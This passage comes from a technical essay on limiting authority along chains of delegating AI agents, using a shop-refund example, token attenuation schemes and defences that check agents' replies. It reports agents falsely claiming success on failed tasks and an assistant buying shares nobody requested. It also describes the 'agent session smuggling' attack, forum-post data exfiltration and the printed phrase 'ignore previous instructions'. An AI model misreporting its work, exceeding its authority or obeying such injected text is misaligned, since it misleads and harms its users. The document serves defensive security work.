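The token for a single hop named the employee as the subject and the support agent as the acting party. OAuth can extend this record by nesting one `act` claim inside another:

```
"sub":   "employee-27",
"act":   { "sub": "billing_agent",
           "act": { "sub": "support_agent" } },
"scope": "refund"
```

The payments agent can now tell which route the request took, which will help anyone investigating a bad refund. But if an injected instruction makes the billing agent ask for 900 dollars, the token contains the same three names in the same order as it would for a legitimate request. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a delegation chain is different from narrowing the authority passed along it. OAuth's nested claims only record who acted for whom.

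Transaction tokens have a similar gap. An IETF draft would use them to carry the user's identity and authorization context along A2A call chains. According to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a related draft for agents doesn't define a way to narrow a token's authority, so the last service in the chain gets the same authority as the one before it.

A payment service that checks only its last caller has even less to go on. The payments agent works for many shops, so its account can probably refund thousands of dollars on any order. In the subset test for one delegation, *T* was what the task requires, *C* what the caller may request and *B* what the receiving agent may carry out. With another hop there are two callers. Let *C*₁ be what the support agent may request and *C*₂ what the billing agent may request. The test becomes

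*T* ⊆ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ *B*

A check on only the last caller leaves out *C*₁, which held the employee's limit. The 900-dollar refund is in both *C*₂ and *B*, so it passes.

Attenuation is the rule that prevents this: an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Muruaga writes the scope at position *i* in the chain as the overlap between the scope at the previous position and what the agent's own role permits:

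*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ

Under this rule, an agent can only pass on authority it holds, so the support agent has to hold a refund permission even though the shop keeps that agent away from payments. The payment service can solve this by accepting the permission only from the payments agent, so that the support agent can pass the permission on but can't use it.

### A server that issues a narrower token at each hop

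An authorization server can enforce the rule if every agent has to ask it for the next token. For the second hop, this would work as follows:

1. The billing agent's software sends the server the token it received and its own token. It names the payments agent as the receiver and asks for a refund of up to 40 dollars on order 1182.
2. The server verifies both tokens and compares the requested scope with the received one.
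3. If the requested scope is no wider, the server issues a new token for the payments agent. Otherwise it refuses.

If a central server issues a token for each hop, its owner keeps control of the whole chain and can apply a new policy or stop issuing tokens at any time. Patil's system for government agencies has a central service of this kind. But each hop requires a round trip to the server, and if the server is down, nobody can delegate.

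The comparison in step 2 is also up to whoever runs the server, because OAuth's token exchange doesn't define how a scope should narrow each time the task is passed on. A server that only checks whether the billing agent may request refunds would issue a token for a 900-dollar refund.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth needs several nested tokens for a chain of delegated tasks and that each token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. The IETF's working draft *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) would reduce the number of round trips by authorizing a group of agents together, with limits for the group and for each member.

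### Tokens that the holder can narrow

A macaroon is a token to which the holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes it as a chain of caveats that progressively narrow the permitted actions. The chain relies on an HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. With a secret key `K`, a refund permission could look like this:

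```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "refund permission 5501")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 1182")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 100")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 40")
```

The shop's server computes the first three codes and gives the support agent the text and `s2`. The support agent adds the 40-dollar caveat, computes `s3`, and passes on the text with only `s3`. The billing agent would need `s2` to remove that caveat, but it never received it. It could add "amount <= 900", but this would have no effect, because every caveat has to hold. A verifier that knows `K` recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with the one it received.

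Every verifier needs `K`, but anyone with `K` can also create new permissions. If the shop gave `K` to the billing company, the company could write itself a refund permission with no caveats. Prakash therefore considers macaroons suitable only where all the verifiers trust each other.

Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each holder can append a signed block with further restrictions. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, so it can check a token without being able to forge one. The restrictions are short rules in a logic language, and all of them must hold. The language has no decimal numbers, so a 40-dollar limit would be in cents: `check if amount($a), $a <= 4000`.

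Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol builds on Biscuit tokens, adding ways to look up an agent's keys and attach the tokens to MCP and A2A messages. In one example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool, spend 5 dollars and allow up to three delegations. It lets a research agent use search and web browsing and spend 50 cents. The research agent lets a short-lived helper use only search and spend 10 cents.

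In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attacks, 100 in each of six categories. An ordinary signed token stopped 400. It missed delegations that exceeded the permitted depth or had no stated reason, because its design gives it no way to check for either. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond.

### A three-hop chain, checked from the last hop back

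Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine a central issuer with tokens that agents narrow themselves. A policy engine issues the root token, and each agent that delegates signs the next one. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the whole chain before it forwards a call. A child token is valid only if

*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations. The marked values belong to the child. Because *d* has to fall at every hop, no chain can go on indefinitely.

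The action and resource have to stay the same, so the shop can't start with "any order by this customer" and narrow it to order 1182 later. The root token has to name the order. AGENTCAP's tokens also have no limit on the amount, but the shop could add one that shrinks in the same way:

| Limit | Root token, held by the support agent | Support agent to billing agent | Billing agent to payments agent |
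|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Resource | Order 1182 | Order 1182 | Order 1182 |
| Maximum amount | 100 dollars | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Calls | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Expires | 14:30 | 14:10 | 14:05 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the payments agent calls the payment function, the gateway works backwards from the last token:

1. **The call itself.** The payments agent is the caller. The call is a refund of no more than 40 dollars on order 1182, the time is before 14:05, and the token has one call left.
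2. **Billing agent to payments agent.** The billing agent's signature is valid, no limit is wider than in the token before, the depth has fallen from 1 to 0, and nobody has revoked the token.
3. **Support agent to billing agent.** The support agent's signature is valid, 40 dollars is within 100, one call is within three, the depth has fallen from 2 to 1, and nobody has revoked this token either.
4. **Root token.** The signature matches the policy engine's key, and the token is still in force.

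If an injected instruction makes the billing agent write 900 dollars into the last token, the token's signature is still valid because the billing agent signed it. Step 2 fails because 900 is more than 40. A gateway that verified only signatures would let the refund through. The payments agent also can't pass the task to another agent, because the next token would need a depth below 0, which isn't permitted.

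The chain has the same gap as the allowlist. If the support agent writes 95 dollars instead of 40 into the first delegation, every later check passes.

### When every refund is small enough

The twelve 90-dollar refunds would pass too, if each had its own chain and its own 100-dollar root. Prakash's budgets wouldn't stop them, because each budget limits only a single token. The verifier leaves adding up spending to the software that runs the agents.

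Delegation adds another way to exceed a total. Attenuation compares a token with its parent, but not with other tokens from the same parent. An agent with permission for one refund could give that permission to two agents. Each child token satisfies *b*′ ≤ *b*, since 1 ≤ 1, but together they allow two refunds. Zhou and Zhang describe this problem with two purchasing agents that may each buy one item and so buy two. To prevent it, the software has to enforce a limit on the sum:

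*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *b*

Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving part of the shared limit in the same step as the check, much like the refund cap in the payment database. If the payment service then times out, the amount should stay reserved until the shop knows whether the money moved.

Attaching the same key to each retry may not prevent duplicates, because an agent may respond to a timeout with a new plan. For example, it might split a $90 refund into two $45 refunds, each with a new key.

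### Budgets and session history

Muruaga's system puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway keeps a record of each session, including the actions so far and how much of six budgets the agents have used. The budgets limit delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, actions across different domains, and computing cost. Delegating a task doesn't reset the budgets, because an agent further down the chain inherits what the session has already used.

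Suppose the shop allows two irreversible effects per session and counts each refund as one. The gateway permits the first two 90-dollar refunds and refuses the third, so the loss is 180 dollars instead of 1,080. Muruaga tested the same pattern with three transfers and a budget of two.

However, the budget counts effects rather than dollars, so it would also refuse a legitimate third refund of 5 dollars. And if the twelve requests arrive in twelve sessions, each session has a new budget and all the requests pass. The shop therefore still needs the payment service to keep a running total for each employee.

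The session history is more useful against harmful combinations of actions. A support agent may need to read customer records and, at other times, send email outside the company. A policy can forbid doing both in one session, so the gateway refuses the email once the agent has read the records. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a record, copying it to a file and sending the file to a colleague.

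Muruaga proves that, under certain assumptions, no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. One assumption is that every forbidden outcome requires some pair of actions on the policy's list. To complete a pair, an agent has to request the second action when the first is already in the history, and the gateway refuses that request.

The result assumes that the list of forbidden pairs is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. If the gateway handled two requests at once, two agents might each complete half of a forbidden pair before either action was in the history. Completeness is the hardest assumption to meet. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list for one benchmark, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

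A further proof concerns the damage an attacker could do after taking over one agent. Let *D*ᵢ be the resources that agent *i* can reach and whose damage score fits within the agent's remaining damage budget. Neither the reachable resources nor the remaining budget can grow from one agent to the next, so *D*ᵢ ⊆ *D*ᵢ₋₁. An attacker who takes over the payments agent can therefore do no more damage than one who takes over the billing agent. The proof doesn't show that the damage would be small, because the set could stay the same size along the whole chain.

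### What the two evaluations measured

Both papers used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another public benchmark for prompt injection, and tested delegation separately.

| Measure | AGENTCAP | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation tests | Rejected all 9 attempts to widen or reuse delegated authority | Correct in all 99 tests, with chains of 2 to 8 hops |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | GPT-4o: from 45.6% to 5.1%. GPT-5.4: from 33.2% to 0% | Data theft: from 75–100% to 0%. Manipulation: from 90.5% to 12.1% |
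| Successful attacks, InjecAgent | GPT-4o: from 23.2% to 8.6%. GPT-5.4: from 12.0% to 0% | Data theft: from 100% to 0%. Direct harm: from 100% to 60.4% |
| Legitimate tasks completed during attacks | Up to 4.2 percentage points fewer | 8.6 points fewer with simulated human approvals, 13.9 without |
| Added delay | 0.15 ms for a three-level chain (median) | 0.05 ms (median), 0.24 ms (99th percentile) |

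The attack rates in the two columns aren't comparable because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran models that could resist an injection on their own, whereas Muruaga assumed that the injection had already succeeded. On AgentDojo, Muruaga's test software inserted the attacker's call after the first legitimate one.

Only the first row concerns delegation. In both cases, the researchers wrote the tests themselves, so the results are good evidence that the software implements its rules but weaker evidence of how it handles attackers who look for cases the rules don't cover. Muruaga also designed attacks that assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system. The system blocked 23 of the 24 variants aimed at forbidden outcomes, and the remaining one succeeded by splitting the attack across two sessions.

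The 60.4% for direct harm covers attacks that need only one permitted action. Bounded Agents checks types of action and the resources they use, but not the values in a call, so a refund of $900 instead of $40 belongs to this group. AGENTCAP checks selected values. For example, its policy engine refuses to issue a token if a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a stranger's email.

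The delay is unlikely to matter. Neither figure includes network time, but Prakash measured a complete delegation between two agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protocol took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, and the models took almost all the rest.

### Sending a request for permission back up the chain

A refusal at the end of the chain isn't always the right result, since a supervisor might want to allow the 900-dollar refund. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a task state for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. In the refund chain, it works like this:

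1. The payments agent finds that it needs approval. It puts its task in this state and adds a message explaining what it needs.
2. The billing agent gave it the task but can't approve the refund, so it puts its own task in the same state.
3. The support agent's software receives the request and sends it to a supervisor.
4. The supervisor approves, and the payments agent receives a credential, preferably over a separate secure channel.
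5. The payments agent can continue immediately. The billing agent should subscribe to updates or check regularly, because it might otherwise not learn that the refund has gone out.

If the credential travels back through the chain instead, every agent along the way can read it. The specification recommends encrypting it in that case and binding it to the agent that requested it. MuleSoft documents a gateway for an earlier version of A2A that returns this state and then accepts an access token inside an ordinary message. In a long chain, any intermediate agent could copy that token.

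Each agent that passes the explanation on to the supervisor may also reword it, so each hop could make the description misleading. AGNTCY recommends showing the approver both the original objective and the exact action. Its own approval feature sends a registered device a notification with the names of the caller, the receiver and the tool. AGNTCY notes that the resulting permission can limit the action, the resource and the task, but not the objective.

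A2A standardizes how an agent asks for permission, but according to AGNTCY, the working draft of the specification leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts, what form it takes and how to revoke it. The draft does forbid an agent to treat the paused state itself as authorization, or to assume that a permission covers later messages in the same task. Suppose the supervisor approves 900 dollars on order 1182, and the billing agent then sends another message in that task asking for 900 dollars on order 1190. A payments agent that considered the whole task approved would pay both.

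The shop and the billing company could define the permission as one refund of 900 dollars on order 1182 by the payments agent, before 17:00. They can't add this permission to the existing chain, because its root allows only 100 dollars, so the shop's server has to issue a new root token. The A2A project has published an extension for such permissions, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), but it was still experimental in May.

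### Stopping a task that is already under way

Suppose the customer finds that the parcel wasn't damaged, and the employee wants to stop the refund. In AGENTCAP, revoking the support agent's token is enough if the payments agent hasn't yet called the payment function. The gateway checks for revocation at every hop, so the tokens further down the chain stop working too.

Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the payments agent's credential doesn't cancel a refund request it has already submitted. A2A has an operation for cancelling a task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The billing agent would also have to cancel the task it gave to the payments agent. The shop should check with the payment service whether the money has moved before telling the customer anything.

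One advantage of tokens like Biscuit is that a verifier can check them offline, but an offline check can't detect that someone has revoked a token. Prakash prefers tokens that expire in less than an hour to a system for revoking them. An hour is long enough for many bad refunds, so a token for the payment function should probably last only a few minutes.

Ibrahim and Li instead keep the delegations in a live graph that software checks for every request, so removing a link takes effect at the next check. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang discuss, also uses a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path remains. If the payments agent works for both the billing agent and a returns agent, the shop can cut off the billing agent without stopping returns.

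AGENTCAP can also revoke tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refusal or suspicious result multiplies the score by 0.7. With the default thresholds, an agent loses permission to change anything after two incidents in a row (a score of 0.39) and all permissions after three (0.27). This limits how long a hijacked agent can look for gaps. But an attacker could use automatic revocation to disrupt the shop, since an email that provokes three forbidden requests would take the support agent out of service.

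### When the chain leaves the company

The checks are harder if the payments agent belongs to a bank. Prakash's protocol lets the bank look up the shop's public key on the shop's domain, but the bank still has to decide whether to trust the shop.

The companies also have to agree on what each limit means. If the shop's tokens permit a "refund" and the bank's software supports only "credit transfers", the bank can't tell whether one is narrower than the other. *InterSAGE* (2026) notes that chains with a single issuer, such as Prakash's, don't detect when the company operating an agent widens the agent's permissions.

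Limits based on history are the hardest to extend. Muruaga's budgets depend on a gateway that handles every action in the session, but the billing company and the bank would each have their own gateway. Unless the two share their records, each gateway counts only the actions it handles. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work, and AGNTCY points to an unfinished IETF draft on sharing authorization information across organizations.

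Until such standards exist, the billing company's server can verify the shop's chain, then issue a token that the bank accepts, with the same limits or tighter ones. The bank can verify that token but not the shop's original limits, so the contract between the shop and the billing company should specify who pays if the billing company translates those limits incorrectly.

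## What should be checked in what the other agent sends back?

The task can still go wrong after the support agent sends a correct request, with every limit intact, to the genuine billing agent. The billing agent's reply becomes part of the support agent's model's next input. If an attacker controls the billing agent, or an injected instruction has reached it, the reply may contain instructions too. The reply can also be false, such as a report of a refund that the billing agent never made.

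### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a remote agent uses the conversation about one task to slip in others. The researchers built a financial assistant that could look up a user's investments and buy shares. It delegated research over A2A to a malicious research assistant. The first demonstration went as follows:

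1. The user asked the financial assistant for their portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on AI market news.
2. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant.
3. Instead of answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions.
4. The financial assistant answered them. Bit by bit, it disclosed its instructions, its tools, the inputs each tool accepts and its earlier conversation with the user.
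5. The research assistant sent the briefing, and the user received it as usual.

In the financial assistant's log, the request is in row 10, the briefing is in row 28, and the smuggled exchange is in the 17 rows between them. The researchers could follow the exchange because their developer interface displayed every step, but an ordinary chat window would probably show only the briefing.

In the second demonstration, the research assistant answered a news request with additional "processing requirements". The financial assistant then used its `buy_stock` tool to buy 10 shares the user had not asked for. This attack requires the attacker to know which tools the financial assistant has, but the first attack can reveal them.

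The researchers demonstrated the attack twice but gave no success rates, and they had not seen it in real use. They attribute the attack to the implicit trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A, and expect the same problem in any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation. A malicious agent can adapt each message to the previous answer, which a planted email can't do.

Some newer models are much harder to hijack through text they read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 injection scenarios. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against the latest Claude models, and in 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the scenarios used planted text, so they didn't test a remote agent that keeps asking questions.

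The delegating agent's software can run five kinds of check on what comes back:

| Check | What makes the decision | Effect on session smuggling | Effect on a false report of a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Code | Removes the questions and instructions | None |
| Search for instructions | Usually a model | May catch them | None |
| Comparison with the original task | Usually a model | May catch them | None |
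| Limit on later tool calls | Code | Blocks the share purchase | None |
| Look-up in the system of record | Code | Reveals the purchase afterwards | Catches it |

### Replies in a fixed format

The strictest check keeps the other agent's sentences away from the model. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built one for assistants that deal with outside companies' agents:

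1. A separate model converts each incoming message into named fields, such as the price per night or the cancellation policy.
2. Ordinary code compares the fields with a list of permitted names, values and types, and deletes everything else.
3. The code replaces names that no list can cover, such as hotel names, with labels. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`.

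The converting model reads the attacker's text and may be misled by it, but the code in step 2 still checks its output. In one test, an outside agent asked for prescription details under the pretext of a "medical compatibility check". The permitted list had no field for prescription details, so the question never reached the assistant. The research assistant's questions would probably have been blocked in the same way.

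Abdelnabi and colleagues tested 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. The security attacks tried to manipulate the assistant's choices or actions. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate of these attacks fell from 60% to 3%, and the quality of the assistant's work didn't decline. In travel planning, the converter alone reduced their success rate from 55% to 1%.

The 3% figure was achieved with a second filter also in use, which makes the user's data less precise before the assistant reads it, such as by turning a full address into "London region". This filter matters more for preventing disclosure. Without protection, outside agents obtained private information in 89% of attacks in travel planning. The converter alone cut that to 21%, the second filter alone to 29%, and both together to 8%. The financial assistant could likewise have disclosed less if its model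 had received less data, since it didn't need the user's portfolio in its context to request a news briefing.

About three quarters of the remaining successful security attacks were offers of genuine products that the user didn't need. The code didn't delete these offers because they were correctly formatted. False data can get through for the same reason, and Abdelnabi and colleagues note that removing the pushy wording may leave the assistant with fewer signs of an attack.

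For the shop, a reply could look like this:

```
status:     refunded       # or refused, or pending
order:      1182           # must match the request
amount:     40.00          # must match the request
currency:   USD
refund_id:  rf_20417       # letters, digits and underscores only
```

If the billing agent sends typed data, the shop doesn't need a converting model. The billing agent may have a legitimate question, such as which of two mugs arrived broken. The form can include a fixed set of such questions, and the shop's software can pass them to the employee instead of letting the support agent's model answer.

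### Searching a reply for instructions

A fixed format can't fully protect against a malicious news briefing, because the briefing has to remain prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two model-based checks in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One scans tool results for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. The other applies to subagents, which Claude Code starts to do parts of a task. When a subagent returns its work, a model reviews everything it did, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

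Both checks add a warning to a suspicious result instead of discarding it, so the delegating agent's model still reads the text and could follow it despite the warning. Anthropic gives no error rate for the check on returning subagents, but its related check on individual actions missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The shop could discard a suspicious reply about a refund, because it can look up the refund elsewhere. It couldn't use the subagent review on a remote billing agent, because it can't observe that agent's actions.

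*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks whether the passage that steered a tool call came from a source with the authority to do so, rather than whether the text looks malicious. To locate that passage, the software examines the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate how much each part of the input contributed to the call.

On average, this method caught 93% of successful attacks and raised false alarms in 7% of other cases. LLM-Guard, an ordinary scanner, caught just over half and raised false alarms in 37% to 41%. However, the shop would have to run its own model, because the method needs access to the model's internals. Gao and colleagues tested only small open models. The method caught 97% of attacks in the shortest inputs but 86% in the longest.

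None of these detectors helps against a false statement, such as "Refund issued" when no refund was made. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out that a false claim about a competitor's product contains no instruction for them to detect, and an agent that acts on it is still pursuing the user's goal.

### Comparing the conversation with the original task

Unit 42 recommends a check called context grounding. The delegating agent's software records the purpose of the user's request at the start, then compares each message from the remote agent with that purpose. If the conversation drifts too far, the software ends the session. An order to buy shares clearly doesn't belong in a reply to a request for news. The clarifying questions are harder to judge, because asking about the user's holdings could help an agent write a relevant briefing.

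*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* demonstrates attacks that evade such comparisons even when advanced models make them. It attributes this partly to vague definitions of what counts as related to a task and partly to checkers that receive only some of the context. Patil's comparison of delegated steps with the original request was also weak against careful paraphrasing.

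Agents often need instructions that they find during a task, such as the steps in a setup guide, and a stricter comparison could block them. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether six defences against prompt injection could distinguish useful instructions from irrelevant ones. All six made agents follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but largely failed to improve how well the agents kept to their tasks.

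Delegation makes the comparison even harder. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which a research agent looked for help with an error on a shopping site and found an attacker's forum post. The post recommended saving the user's session data, which can give access to an account, and uploading it to a "validation service". Each agent that passed the advice on summarized it again, so the agent that uploaded the data saw only a description of a routine engineering task. The check therefore needs the user's own words, as OpenAI's injection detector does.

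### Limiting tools after an outside reply

Code can also restrict what an agent may do once it has read an outside reply, whatever the reply contains:

```
on_message_from_remote_agent(session):
    session.outside_text = true

before_tool(tool, args, session):
    if session.outside_text and tool not in ALLOWED_AFTER_REPLY:
        refuse, or ask the user through the application
```

If `buy_stock` had not been on that list, the financial assistant couldn't have bought the shares. The software has to set the flag when the remote agent's first message arrives, because the assistant bought the shares before the final reply. It also has to pass the flag on to any agent the assistant delegates to. Otherwise the assistant could ask a trading agent, which hasn't read any outside text, to buy the shares.

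To prevent disclosure, the limit must also cover messages to the remote agent. The financial assistant revealed its tools and history by answering questions. After the first request, the software could allow only answers from a fixed form.

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a related defence, ControlValve, which draws up a graph of the permitted calls between agents. Both approaches interfere with legitimate actions that depend on the reply, such as "buy ten shares if the news is good". The user then has to confirm the purchase.

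### A refund that the billing agent never made

Suppose the billing agent returns the form above with the status `refunded`, but no refund was made. The format is valid, the text contains no instruction, the reply fits the task, and the support agent calls no forbidden tool. The support agent then wrongly tells the employee that the customer has the money.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task it failed. The paper studied recorded customer-service tests of eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's software checked whether each agent had left the database in the correct state. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, or roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs. In the telecom tests, where a simulated user could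 also verify the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs.

A second model that reads the transcript is little help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test environment for refunds in which an agent's messages affect the customer but change nothing else.

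The shop's software therefore has to check the payment records. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested such a check on a live data service, where seven models had to copy a file to another site or delete it everywhere. An operator set the condition for success in advance. A program outside the agent's session then read the state of the service every three seconds until a 30-second deadline.

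Of 56 copying runs without an added fault, 23 missed the deadline, and the agents reported success in 21 of those. In 20 of the 21, the agent had looked at the service before reporting. Some agents found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway, while others mistook an accepted transfer job for a finished one. In a follow-up test, agents that knew the exact condition and deadline missed the deadline in only 8 of 56 runs, but they still reported 6 of those 8 as complete.

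Orzechowski and colleagues then let agents report completion only after the program had confirmed it, and gave them a few chances to recover if it hadn't. Of 162 runs, 159 ended in a confirmed completion, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three were explicitly reported as unverified. For the two models with billing data, the check raised the cost of running the model by 5% to 17%.

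For the refund, the shop's code could write the condition before it delegates the task:

```
exactly one refund where
    order      = 1182
    amount     = 40.00 USD
    recipient  = the card that paid for the order
    created    after the request and before the deadline
    status     = accepted by the payment provider
```

The software should read the records through the shop's own read-only account with the payment provider. Asking the billing agent again would only produce a second report from the same agent. The `refund_id` in its reply helps the software find the record but doesn't prove that the refund was made. If the shop can't get read-only access, it could require a receipt signed by the payment provider.

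If the software finds the refund, the support agent can tell the employee that the provider has accepted it, but not that the money has reached the customer's account. If the deadline passes without a matching record, or the records are unavailable, the support agent should report that the refund is unconfirmed. In the file experiment, the software could safely ask an agent to try again. But a second refund request could pay the customer twice, so it must carry the same key as the first or wait for a person.

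The look-up verifies only what the condition covers. If the billing agent refunded 40 dollars on order 1182 and another 900 on order 1190, the condition would still hold. The shop can catch the extra refund by also listing every refund the billing agent made in the same period.

Some tasks don't leave such a clear record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a goal such as making a document accurate can't generally be reduced to one condition. A model then has to judge the result, but it can do so without the agent's account of its own work. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate model receives only the original task and access to the computer. It rejects evidence found only in a side file the working agent created, because the requested change has to be in the document or database named in the task.

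### Confirming an action before it happens

A check on the reply can't undo what an agent has already done. In the second Unit 42 demonstration, the financial assistant bought the shares before the final reply arrived, and that reply was an ordinary news summary. An after-tool hook that inspected the reply would have run too late and found nothing wrong. Checking the trading records would have revealed the purchase, but only after it was made.

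The user should therefore confirm consequential actions beforehand, through a channel the model can't influence. Unit 42 recommends pausing the run and asking the user in a fixed part of the application or through a push notification. The text of the question should come from the pending call, as in the refund check for ADK. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer a change would cost $69, got the customer's consent and then charged $209. A dialog box that took the amount from the call would have shown $209.

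People also miss dangerous requests, especially after seeing many permission prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replace one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's own classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results when it made the classifier the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

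But Claude Code's ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, which supports asking a supervisor only about exceptions such as the 900-dollar refund.
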